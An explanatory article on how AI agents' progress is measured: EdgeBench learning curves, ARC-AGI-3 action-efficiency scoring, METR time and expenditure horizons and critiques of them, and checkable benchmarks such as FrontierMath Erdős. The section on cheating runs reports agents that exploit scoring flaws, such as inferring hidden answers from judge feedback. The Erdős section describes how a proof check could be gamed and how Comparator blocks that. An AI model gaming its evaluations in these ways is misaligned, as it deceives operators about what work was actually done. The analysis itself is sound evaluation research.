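| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 |

Scores run from 0 to 100. Every model had at least two thirds of its final score after two hours, and then improved more and more slowly. *EdgeBench* describes the average curve with the formula

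S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time since the start of the run, S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, and t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of S_max. The exponent β controls how concentrated the progress is. An agent takes 81^(1/β) times as long to reach 90% of S_max as to reach 10%, which is 81 times as long if β is 1 and about 530 times as long if β is 0.7.

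A hypothetical agent with S_max = 60, t_mid = 1 hour and β = 0.7 would score 30 after one hour, about 37 after 2 hours, 51 after 12 and 57 after 72. It would gain 14 points between hours 2 and 12, but only 6 between hours 12 and 72, which is also a sixfold increase in time. Its rate of improvement would be about 10 points an hour after one hour and less than half a point an hour after twelve.

Now suppose another agent has the same β but a ceiling of 45, and reaches half of that ceiling in only 12 minutes. It leads 34 to 30 after one hour, is about level after two, and trails 43 to 51 after twelve. Which agent learns faster depends on how long the operator is willing to wait.

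The formula follows from a simple model of how work progresses. Let x = S/S_max be the share of the attainable score that the agent already has. Progress needs something that already works, since an agent can only debug a program that runs, and it also needs something left to gain. If every finished part of the task helps about equally with every unfinished part, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x). The model further assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required. An agent that searches at a steady pace then climbs in difficulty with the logarithm of time, which gives

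dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Moving everything that contains x to one side gives

dx / [x(1 − x)] = β d(log t)

and integrating both sides gives

log(x / (1 − x)) = β log(t / t_mid)

where t_mid enters as the time at which x = 1/2. Solving for x and multiplying by S_max produces the formula for S(t).

The curve closely fits the averages over all 134 tasks, with an R² of at least 0.997 for each of the five models (1 would be a perfect fit). This is only limited evidence for the curve, because an average of many curves that can only rise will be smooth whatever the cause. Predicting later results is a harder test. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the remaining hours with a typical error of less than one point.

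But the fit does little to support the explanation. Three other S-shaped curves, which follow from different assumptions about progress, fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390 for this one. The researchers accept that the data cannot show which curve is right, and prefer their formula because of the mechanism behind it. The data do rule out steady improvement with the logarithm of time, which had an error of 0.717.

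Progress on a single task is much less regular than the average. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational wave from detector data. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, but only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in jumps, with long stretches of failed attempts between them. An operator watching a single run could not use the formula to predict when the next jump would come, or whether there would be one. The score could also exceed S_max, which is fitted only to the period observed, because a longer run might reach parts of a task that had been out of reach.

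### Learning or luck

With enough attempts, a best-so-far score also rises through luck alone. *EdgeBench* reports a test of this on 17 tasks, comparing Claude Opus 4.8's score from 12 hours of continuous work with its best score from six two-hour attempts, each started from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

Luck alone therefore does not explain the curves. It is less clear that learning explains the whole 6.9-point difference, because each restart deleted the agent's files as well as its notes and its memory of the judge's feedback. An agent that kept its files could get further without having learned anything. Some of these tasks involve thousands of lines of code, and an agent that has to start over every two hours may run out of time. An experiment that deleted the work but kept the notes would separate the effect of learning from the effect of accumulated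 work.

An agent's capacity to remember also affects its performance. The researchers tested Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context window of 200,000 tokens and with one of a million. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, even though it could save notes in files in both cases.

EdgeBench measures how fast agents improve per hour, and ranking them by improvement per submission gives a different order. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of submissions that improved on its previous best, yet it finished well behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 got the highest final score with fewer submissions than GPT-5.5. Hourly measurements also include delays unrelated to learning. OpenAI's service was often interrupted during the later hours of GPT-5.4's runs, which may have lowered its scores. The researchers left such interruptions in because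 operators face them too.

Newer models learn faster by this measure. To reduce the effect of what models already knew, the researchers chose 18 tasks on which models from different dates scored about the same on their first attempt, roughly 7 points. They measured how many points each model gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), which is a doubling about every 74 days. The published trend is slower because it is a line fitted through the top two models at each release date. It doubles about every three months, which would be about a 5.4-fold increase over 221 days.

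Models with the same first score may still differ in what they already know. A newer model may know techniques from its training that only become useful once it has a working first version, and using them would look like learning. The trend also cannot continue for long on these tasks, because a model that starts at 7 on a scale of 100 can gain at most 93 points.

ByteDance builds models, so it has an interest in how they are measured, though none of the five in the main comparison is its own. It has released 51 of the tasks, so outsiders can check part of the work. A bigger limitation for comparing agents with their operators is that no person worked on the tasks under the same rules. Experts needed an average of 57 hours, but there is no curve of their scores after 2 or 12 hours. EdgeBench can therefore show that agents improve quickly, but not that they improve faster than people.

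### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

People and agents take the same test in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games apply a 2019 argument by François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and the rules. Early levels introduce the rules and later ones combine them. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent that explores unknown environments, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. Another 110 games are private, and the Foundation uses 55 of these for its official scores of leading models.

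*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports tests of the games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that each game met this standard, and a typical person would fail some of them. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes.

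For each level, the human baseline h is the number of actions taken by roughly the middle player among those who completed it. If an agent takes a actions, its score for the level is

s = min(1.15, h/a)²

and an unfinished level scores zero. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. At about that point the official test stops the attempt. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for many bad levels. (The paper's text gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but squaring 1.15 gives 132%.)

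For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the score is

E = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + n·sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) )

Later levels count for more, and an agent's score on a game cannot exceed the weighted share of the levels it has finished. Its total score is the average of its game scores.

Suppose a game has five levels. An agent matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, needs twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5. Its weighted sum is 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.75 out of 15, so it scores 32% even though it finished four of the five levels.

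The score counts only actions in the game, and an agent can reason for as long as it likes between moves, so the score measures sample efficiency and ignores computing. In early 2026 people were ahead on both sample efficiency and cost. A participant cost about $20 for each game solved, while the Foundation put the cost of running a strong model on the full set at tens of thousands of dollars. Even a total of $10,000 would be $74 for each of the 135 games.

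*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report by the Foundation, treats action efficiency as another name for learning efficiency. The two are close but not identical, because the action count includes actions a player would need even with perfect knowledge of the game. Suppose a level takes at least 20 actions, and a person finishes it in 30 and an agent in 40. The ratio h/a is 0.75, but the person used 10 extra actions to find out what to do and the agent used 20, so the agent was only half as efficient at learning. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that similar efficiency does not show that people and models formed the same ideas about a game, and that human efficiency should not define good reasoning.

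### Why the software around the model matters

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model on the official test was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a score of 0.50%. Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a verified score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5*. In September, the Foundation published two verified scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

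The difference between the two September scores comes from the harness, the software around the model. The model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike and which the Foundation uses for comparisons. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

Context matters this much because it holds what the agent has learned about the game so far. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so a full record of the moves soon fills the available space. If the harness drops the wrong parts, the agent has to use more actions to relearn what it forgot. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let the model write small programs to search its own history. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, but on another public game the model scored 0.0% with or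 without the harness.

The Foundation took this as evidence that a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of particular games, and decided in the spring that its official scores would come from tests without a harness. That is reasonable for a test of the model. But an operator uses the model and its harness together, so the higher score may be more relevant to operators with access to OpenAI's features.

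A score of 62.7% is close to human efficiency. An agent that finished every level with the same efficiency would get this score by taking about 26% more actions than the baseline. An agent that scores 99.9% has finished nearly everything and was about as efficient as the baseline overall. The score does not show how far ahead of people the agent might be, because the total cannot exceed 100%.

Practice on similar games could also explain part of the rise. The Foundation believes that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although nobody had given it that code. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones to make such practice less useful. But a company can invent thousands of games of the same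 general kind and train a model on them. The model would then need few actions in a new game because it had practised on similar ones, and the score would not count that practice.

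## Measuring agents against people

ARC-AGI-3 scores don't account for monetary cost, so an operator cannot use them to decide whether an agent or a person is the better use of a budget. Score-expenditure curves can show which is better, because they plot each one's score against the money, time or tokens spent. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a review of the measures people can derive from these curves.

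### Two curves and what to read from them

Suppose that spending x dollars on a task gets these scores from a person and an agent:

s_H(x) = x/25

s_A(x) = 40x/(x + 200)

The numbers are invented. The person gains a point for every $25 spent. The agent gains points five times as fast at first but then slows down, and its score approaches 40 without reaching it. METR draws its curves in roughly this shape because, on most tasks so far, agents have done better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

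The simplest measure is the score at a fixed budget. With $200, the agent scores 20 and the person 8, while with $1,000 the agent scores 33 and the person 40. Most published test results are scores at a single budget, so readers can't tell whether the order would reverse at another.

Human-equivalent expenditure is what a person would have to spend to match the agent's score:

s_H⁻¹(s_A(B)) = 25 × 40B/(B + 200) = 1,000B/(B + 200)

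The function s_H⁻¹ is the inverse of the person's curve, so it converts a score into the dollars the person would need to reach it. An agent with $200 does work that would cost $500 from the person, or five hours at $100 an hour.

A time horizon gives a similar figure from pass-or-fail results. For each task, researchers choose a reference score s̄ and find the time a person needs to reach it:

t = s_H⁻¹(s̄), measured in hours

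The agent passes if s_A(B) ≥ s̄. In the example, an agent with $200 passes at any reference score up to 20, so its horizon is five hours. Real agents are less orderly and will pass some long tasks while failing some short ones. METR therefore gives an agent many tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the chance of success is one half when t = h. The exponent β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1.

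A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, expressed in human hours. A five-hour horizon does not mean that the agent is better than a person with five hours, because the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length, while the length itself comes from the times of people who succeeded.

The expenditure horizon is a direct comparison. It is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as the person:

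largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

The two curves cross at a budget of $800 (x + 200 = 1,000), where the agent and the person both score 32. On this task, the agent scores higher than the person on any smaller budget and lower on any larger one.

The operator should nevertheless stop paying for the agent well before $800. The cost saving is

largest value of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x = largest value of 1,000x/(x + 200) − x

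and it peaks where one more dollar buys the same improvement from either of them. That happens when 200,000/(x + 200)² = 1, or x ≈ $247. The agent has then scored about 22, which would have cost $553 from the person, so the saving is about $306. An operator who wants a score of 50 can spend $247 on the agent and have the person do the rest, for $944 in total instead of $1,250. This assumes that the person still gains a point per $25 when starting from the agent's work.

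The last measure is the cost ratio at a fixed score s:

s_H⁻¹(s) / s_A⁻¹(s)

At a score of 20, the ratio is $500 / $200 = 2.5. For this agent, the ratio at score s is (40 − s)/8, so it falls steadily from nearly 5 at very low scores to 1 at a score of 32.

Some tasks are scored only as right or wrong. For these, METR's review mentions a measure by Erol and colleagues that divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If a $5 attempt succeeds one time in four, a right answer costs $20 on average, provided somebody can recognise it at no cost.

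### When the agent leads at every budget

Suppose a stronger agent scores x/10. It beats the person at every budget, which is called dominance, and several of the measures stop working.

| Measure | Agent scoring 40x/(x + 200) | Agent scoring x/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on $200 | 20 | 20 |
| Human-equivalent expenditure on $200 | $500 | $500 |
| Expenditure horizon | $800 | None |
| Largest cost saving | $306 | No limit |
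| Cost ratio at a score of 10 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Cost ratio at a score of 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cost ratio at a score of 36 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The stronger agent has no expenditure horizon because the curves never cross, and its cost saving is 1.5 times whatever the operator spends. At a budget of $200, the two agents look identical. Only the cost ratio still describes the stronger agent's lead, and it has to be measured at more than one score because both agents have the same ratio at a score of 20.

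Even the cost ratio can only be calculated at a score that people can reach. If no person has ever scored 90 on the task, there is no human cost to compare with the agent's $900. Time horizons have already had a similar problem. METR's review cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which capped agents at 2.5 million tokens because without the cap they succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a horizon.

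### Six agents in a training contest

In July 2026, METR applied the expenditure horizon to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) says the contest was chosen because it has one clear score, progress has been fairly regular, and improvements are cheap to check. Some of the contest's ideas, notably Muon, a method of updating a network's weights, have also spread to much larger models.

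Nobody had recorded the volunteers' hours, so METR had to estimate the cost of human progress. It interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% cut in training time, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. Most of that time had gone into ideas that failed. METR also asked an AI model to judge the effort behind recent contributions, which gave a roughly similar figure, and settled on $2,500 per 1%. This is weak evidence for a human curve, and METR calls the estimates highly uncertain. It was also surprised that the effort per improvement had stayed about the same, since people usually find the easy improvements first.

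METR then ran six agents, each built on a different model. All of them started from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. They had continuous use of four servers with H100 chips and, according to The Decoder, up to $10,000 each. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its harness was probably wasteful, but judges from the shape of the curves that a cheaper one would not have changed the horizons dramatically.

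All the raw curves overstated the agents' progress. Training time varies slightly between runs of the same code, so tracking the best time so far favors lucky runs. When METR retested the final versions, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, roughly a second of training time. Only about 70% of the best models' contributions were good enough for the speedrun's maintainer to accept.

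The resulting expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000, so the best agents were better value than a skilled volunteer for budgets up to a few thousand dollars. By the end of the run they were far behind the volunteer, because $10,000 of human work at METR's rate would have bought about 4%.

These dollar figures are only as reliable as the $2,500 estimate. If the person in the invented example needed $50 per point instead of $25, the expenditure horizon would rise from $800 to $1,800, but the score at the crossing would rise only from 32 to 36. METR argues more generally that when an agent's curve is flattening, an error in the estimate of human costs changes the dollar value of the crossing much more than its score. The claim that Opus 4.8 could find about 1.5% is therefore safer than a particular dollar figure for its horizon.

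An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget may not keep its lead at $10,000, even though an operator could spend the larger budget on ten $1,000 runs. METR explains this with a model in which improvements are like apples on a tree and an agent can reach only the lower branches. The agent picks those apples at low cost, so they are gone by the second run. Under this model, earlier human work should not affect how an agent compares with people, but earlier work by agents should make it look worse. METR therefore wanted a starting point recent enough that the AI models had not seen later records in training, but old enough that other agents had not already found the improvements within their reach.

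The study has other limitations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains models on the speedrun. METR took the horizons from single long runs, and an agent told it had only $3,000 might have planned its work differently. The study also tested agents only on their own. A person with an agent may do better than either alone, though METR cites an earlier experiment by Becker and colleagues as evidence that AI help can make people's results worse. Stronger models than the six tested have come out since.

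### Time horizons up to November 2026

METR is known for its chart of time horizons, which began with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and compared those times with the success rates of AI models. Lee (2026) lists some of the results in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

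The last of these figures is much less certain than the others, and METR's David Rein has called the measurement "extremely noisy." Estimating a horizon requires both tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it cannot, and METR was running out of the latter. In January METR (2026) had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of those take a person eight hours or more. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

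Because there are so few failures, the estimates also depend more on the method of analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and those for earlier models by less.

METR published a new version on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, compared with about four months before. Over a year, the horizon would grow about tenfold at the new rate and eightfold at the old one. Because the tasks also changed, the difference is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

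Agents fail more often on longer tasks, which gives METR the failures it needs, but having people attempt these tasks is expensive. METR normally sets a task's length to the average time of the people who completed it, and uses an estimate if nobody did. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already written in March that the times for long tasks were more often guessed than measured (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The new tasks extend the scale further into this range. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR estimates that they would take people far longer than the tasks in the original suite.

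Agents did worse than people on the new tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than human scorers did. In another, models designed new tests of AI models, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful, though press accounts differ. Both findings fit what Kirgis and colleagues saw in open-ended research, where agents did the engineering well but made poor choices about what to do with it.

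Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people take. Difficulty does rise this way over most of the range, but it hardly rises at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it is much harder.

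In the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40, mostly through the flat stretch of the curve. Over the next 14 months it rose from 40 minutes to about 12 hours, all on the steep part. If Fithian is right, recent progress has been more impressive than a straight line on the chart suggests, and the early doublings are a poor guide to how fast later ones should come.

### The people behind the baseline

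Every time horizon depends on which people were timed. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR used an exceedingly small and biased sample of its own peers, so we can learn almost nothing from the chart. He also objects to the tasks, citing METR's own published list of how they differ from real work: a computer can score every task, the agent never has to deal with other agents and rarely has to conserve limited resources, and few mistakes have serious consequences.

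*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tests part of the first objection by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. If everyone METR timed were half as fast as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the horizons would still double in the same number of months. The reanalysis found this pattern, and no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

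METR had left out people's failed attempts, which makes tasks look quicker than they are. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. For Opus 4.6, that gives a range of about 5 to 28 hours, before accounting for statistical noise.

The trend is therefore more reliable than Witkin allows, except that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, the human times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. But somebody who wants to know whether an agent can do a day's work needs the actual length of the horizon, and Witkin has a strong case that this is uncertain. Each task was timed on only a handful of people, too few to tell whether a 12-hour horizon means one working day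 or three.

Flaws in the human baseline can also understate agents' abilities, contrary to what critics expect. Leaving out people's failed attempts made the agents look worse than they were, and testing a larger, more representative group of people might well raise the agents' time horizons.

### Runs in which the agent cheats

A horizon also depends on what counts as success. Some agents pass a task by exploiting a scoring flaw, as the agent in EdgeBench did when it worked out the hidden answers from the judge's reports. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how such runs were scored. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

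An agent's measured time horizon is lowest when cheating runs count as failures, highest when they count as successes, and in between when they are left out. This choice can move the estimate between 11 and 270 hours, a difference equal to more than sixteen months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Improving the human baseline would not remove this difference, because it comes from how the agent's runs are scored.

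Runs in which an agent fooled the scorer without doing the task can reasonably be counted in more than one way. An operator who needs the work done gets nothing from such a run, so for that purpose it is a failure. But the agent might have managed the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed, in which case counting a failure understates its ability. Dropping these runs could leave an easier set of tasks, because agents may cheat most often on the tasks they find hardest. Counting them as failures gives the lowest score, which is the most useful one for deciding what to delegate now, while the high score from counting them as successes mostly reflects the weakness of the scoring.

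### Benchmarks and everyday work

The most serious challenge to the chart comes from OpenAI's and Google's own figures on how often agents succeed at their researchers' real tasks, which the technology writer Ramez Naam collected in November 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

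Part of this gap arises because the six to nine hours are extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that each five-point gain doubles the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon Naam shows on METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and about 27 times Google's. The models in the companies' data are newer, so the real gap is probably somewhat larger than this, but it may be smaller than Naam's.

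Another part of the gap comes from the choice of people. METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer. As Naam acknowledges, METR knew that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A job that takes a newcomer five hours and an expert half an hour is a five-hour task on METR's scale but a half-hour task inside OpenAI. If the full factor of ten applies, a gap of 33 to 41 times shrinks to about three or four times.

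This does not make Naam's figures wrong, because the right human time to use depends on the comparison. An operator who has worked on the same system for years is the fast expert, so an agent must finish in less than the expert's half hour to surpass that operator. METR's scale is more useful to someone deciding whether to hire a contractor for an unfamiliar job.

Naam's claim about growth is harder to judge because it depends on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for March and October 2026 on tasks in two bands, grouped by how long the tasks take people. Fitting the earlier logistic curve to these rates gives a rough horizon for each month, using the bands' midpoints on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

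| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is close to METR's trend, but the 80% horizon barely changes. The 80% horizon matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since his figure includes a correction and this one comes from extending a line through two points far below the range of the data. The same seven months can therefore show rapid progress or very little, depending on which horizon is used.

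The 80% horizon may lag because some failures are unrelated to task length. Suppose that 15% of the tasks researchers give an agent are impossible because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. The agent must then succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β = 1, its 80% horizon drops from a quarter of h to a sixteenth, while its 50% horizon drops by less than a third. A person would fail the impossible tasks too. Naam corrected OpenAI's figure for such tasks, and reports that uncertainty about the size of the correction does not change his overall conclusions much.

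Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, and success rates within each band would then rise more slowly than ability. Success rates could instead rise faster than ability if people learn which jobs agents do well and stop giving them the rest. Company data reflect what people chose to delegate, while a benchmark holds the tasks fixed, so neither can replace the other.

None of these replies removes the gap. OpenAI's researchers see agents succeed at 46% of research tasks that take an expert two to four hours, which is less than METR's chart might lead a reader to expect. The chart is good evidence of how quickly agents are improving at well-specified tasks that a computer can score, but poor evidence of how much of an expert's day they can take over.

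A single time horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If one operator monitors training runs and another writes that code, the same model's time horizon would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

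## Measuring agents on work no person can do or mark

Measuring an agent's time horizon requires people who can finish the task, and an ordinary benchmark requires people who can write the questions and recognise a right answer. Such people are harder to find as agents improve. Researchers have tried to do without them by using unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check, contests between systems, searches for contradictions in a system's own answers, and tests in which models question and criticise one another.

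### Why tests written by people wear out

A question helps to measure an agent only if the result is in doubt. In the usual statistical model of testing, the information a question gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of answering correctly. This is largest at p = 0.5 and about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99, so 25 questions that the agent has a 99% chance of getting right give about as much information as one that it has a 50% chance of getting right. Questions that it nearly always gets wrong are just as uninformative.

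Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use the same idea to model how a benchmark ages:

discriminating power of a question = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and φ is a function that peaks when the two are equal. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to it. As models improve, c rises while θ stays fixed, so the benchmark needs new questions with θ close to c. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing these questions rises at an increasing rate, because few people can write them. This is plausible, but their evidence that experts are scarce comes from micro1, a platform that deals in expert work.

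The decline can be quick. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in early 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a revised version of that tier.

Expert marking allows harder questions, but it is slow. First Proof (2026) tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research without publishing the answer. In October 2026, thirty reviewers spent two days grading five systems' solutions to ten problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. The best system solved nine, and another solved the tenth. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, for $36. A harder set would need more problems of this kind, and the experts would have to meet again to grade each new group of systems.

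*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "post-comprehension regime" for the point at which people can no longer write hard enough questions, confirm a proposed answer, mark a solution as a whole, or tell a difficult question from a badly posed one. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in a May 2026 newsletter, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, that new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four things: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or experts who do better than the models.

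### Unsolved problems with checkable proofs

Unsolved problems can test an agent without anyone who is better at them, and the agent cannot have memorised the answers, but a correct solution can be hard to recognise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, released in January 2026, used problems that ask for an object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that is hard to find but that a program can check. This excludes most open problems in mathematics, which ask for a general proof. The checking programs can also be faulty, and nobody can solve a problem if no suitable object exists.

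*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) requires formal proofs, a format that covers far more of mathematics. The benchmark has 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked the ones he found most interesting and difficult. He included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

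Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is an example. Every subset of {1, 2, 4, 8} has a different sum. Continuing to double gives a set of n numbers with this property, the largest of which is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that in any set of n positive whole numbers with this property, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

The agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. For example, a proof that some even number is greater than 10 might give the number 12, a derivation of 12 > 10, and the fact that 12 = 6 + 6. The kernel can check each part without an explanation for the choice of 12. It checks long proofs the same way, so nobody has to follow the argument to know that it is valid.

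An agent might still try to cheat, for example by adding the conjecture as an axiom or by redefining one of its terms to make the conjecture trivial. A second program, Comparator, guards against this. It holds a trusted copy of the conjecture and accepts a submission only if the proof is of the identical statement, uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and passes a fresh check by the kernel.

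No program can check that the Lean statement means what the mathematician meant. An AI system translated 18 of the 68 conjectures into Lean and Bloom reviewed the translations, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that errors may remain. The original problem can also be ambiguous. In an earlier project by Tsoukalas and colleagues, one Erdős problem used the word "density" without specifying which kind. Their agent disproved the conjecture under one reading and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

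Five models had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with $300, 72 hours, no internet access and an offline library of 476,000 papers. GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3%), one at a cost of $218 and the other at $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Two successes against none would normally be too few to show a difference between the models. But Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different setup. The table includes both kinds of attempt.

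| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt. The other models had one attempt at each problem, and none solved either. Astra's lead on these two problems is therefore unlikely to be luck.

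Each success is also very strong evidence that the agent did something its operators could not, but it does not show how hard the problem was for people. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and had straightforward solutions that nobody had looked for. He chose these 68 partly to avoid such problems, and most have had decades of attention. Some may still have easy solutions, and a valid Lean proof may be one that nobody yet understands.

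The scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because formalising a proof can be harder than finding it. An OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem with an ordinary written proof of 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not contain. The benchmark also gives the agent its questions, so it does not test whether the agent can formulate them. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to work out what the crucial lemmas should say than to prove them.

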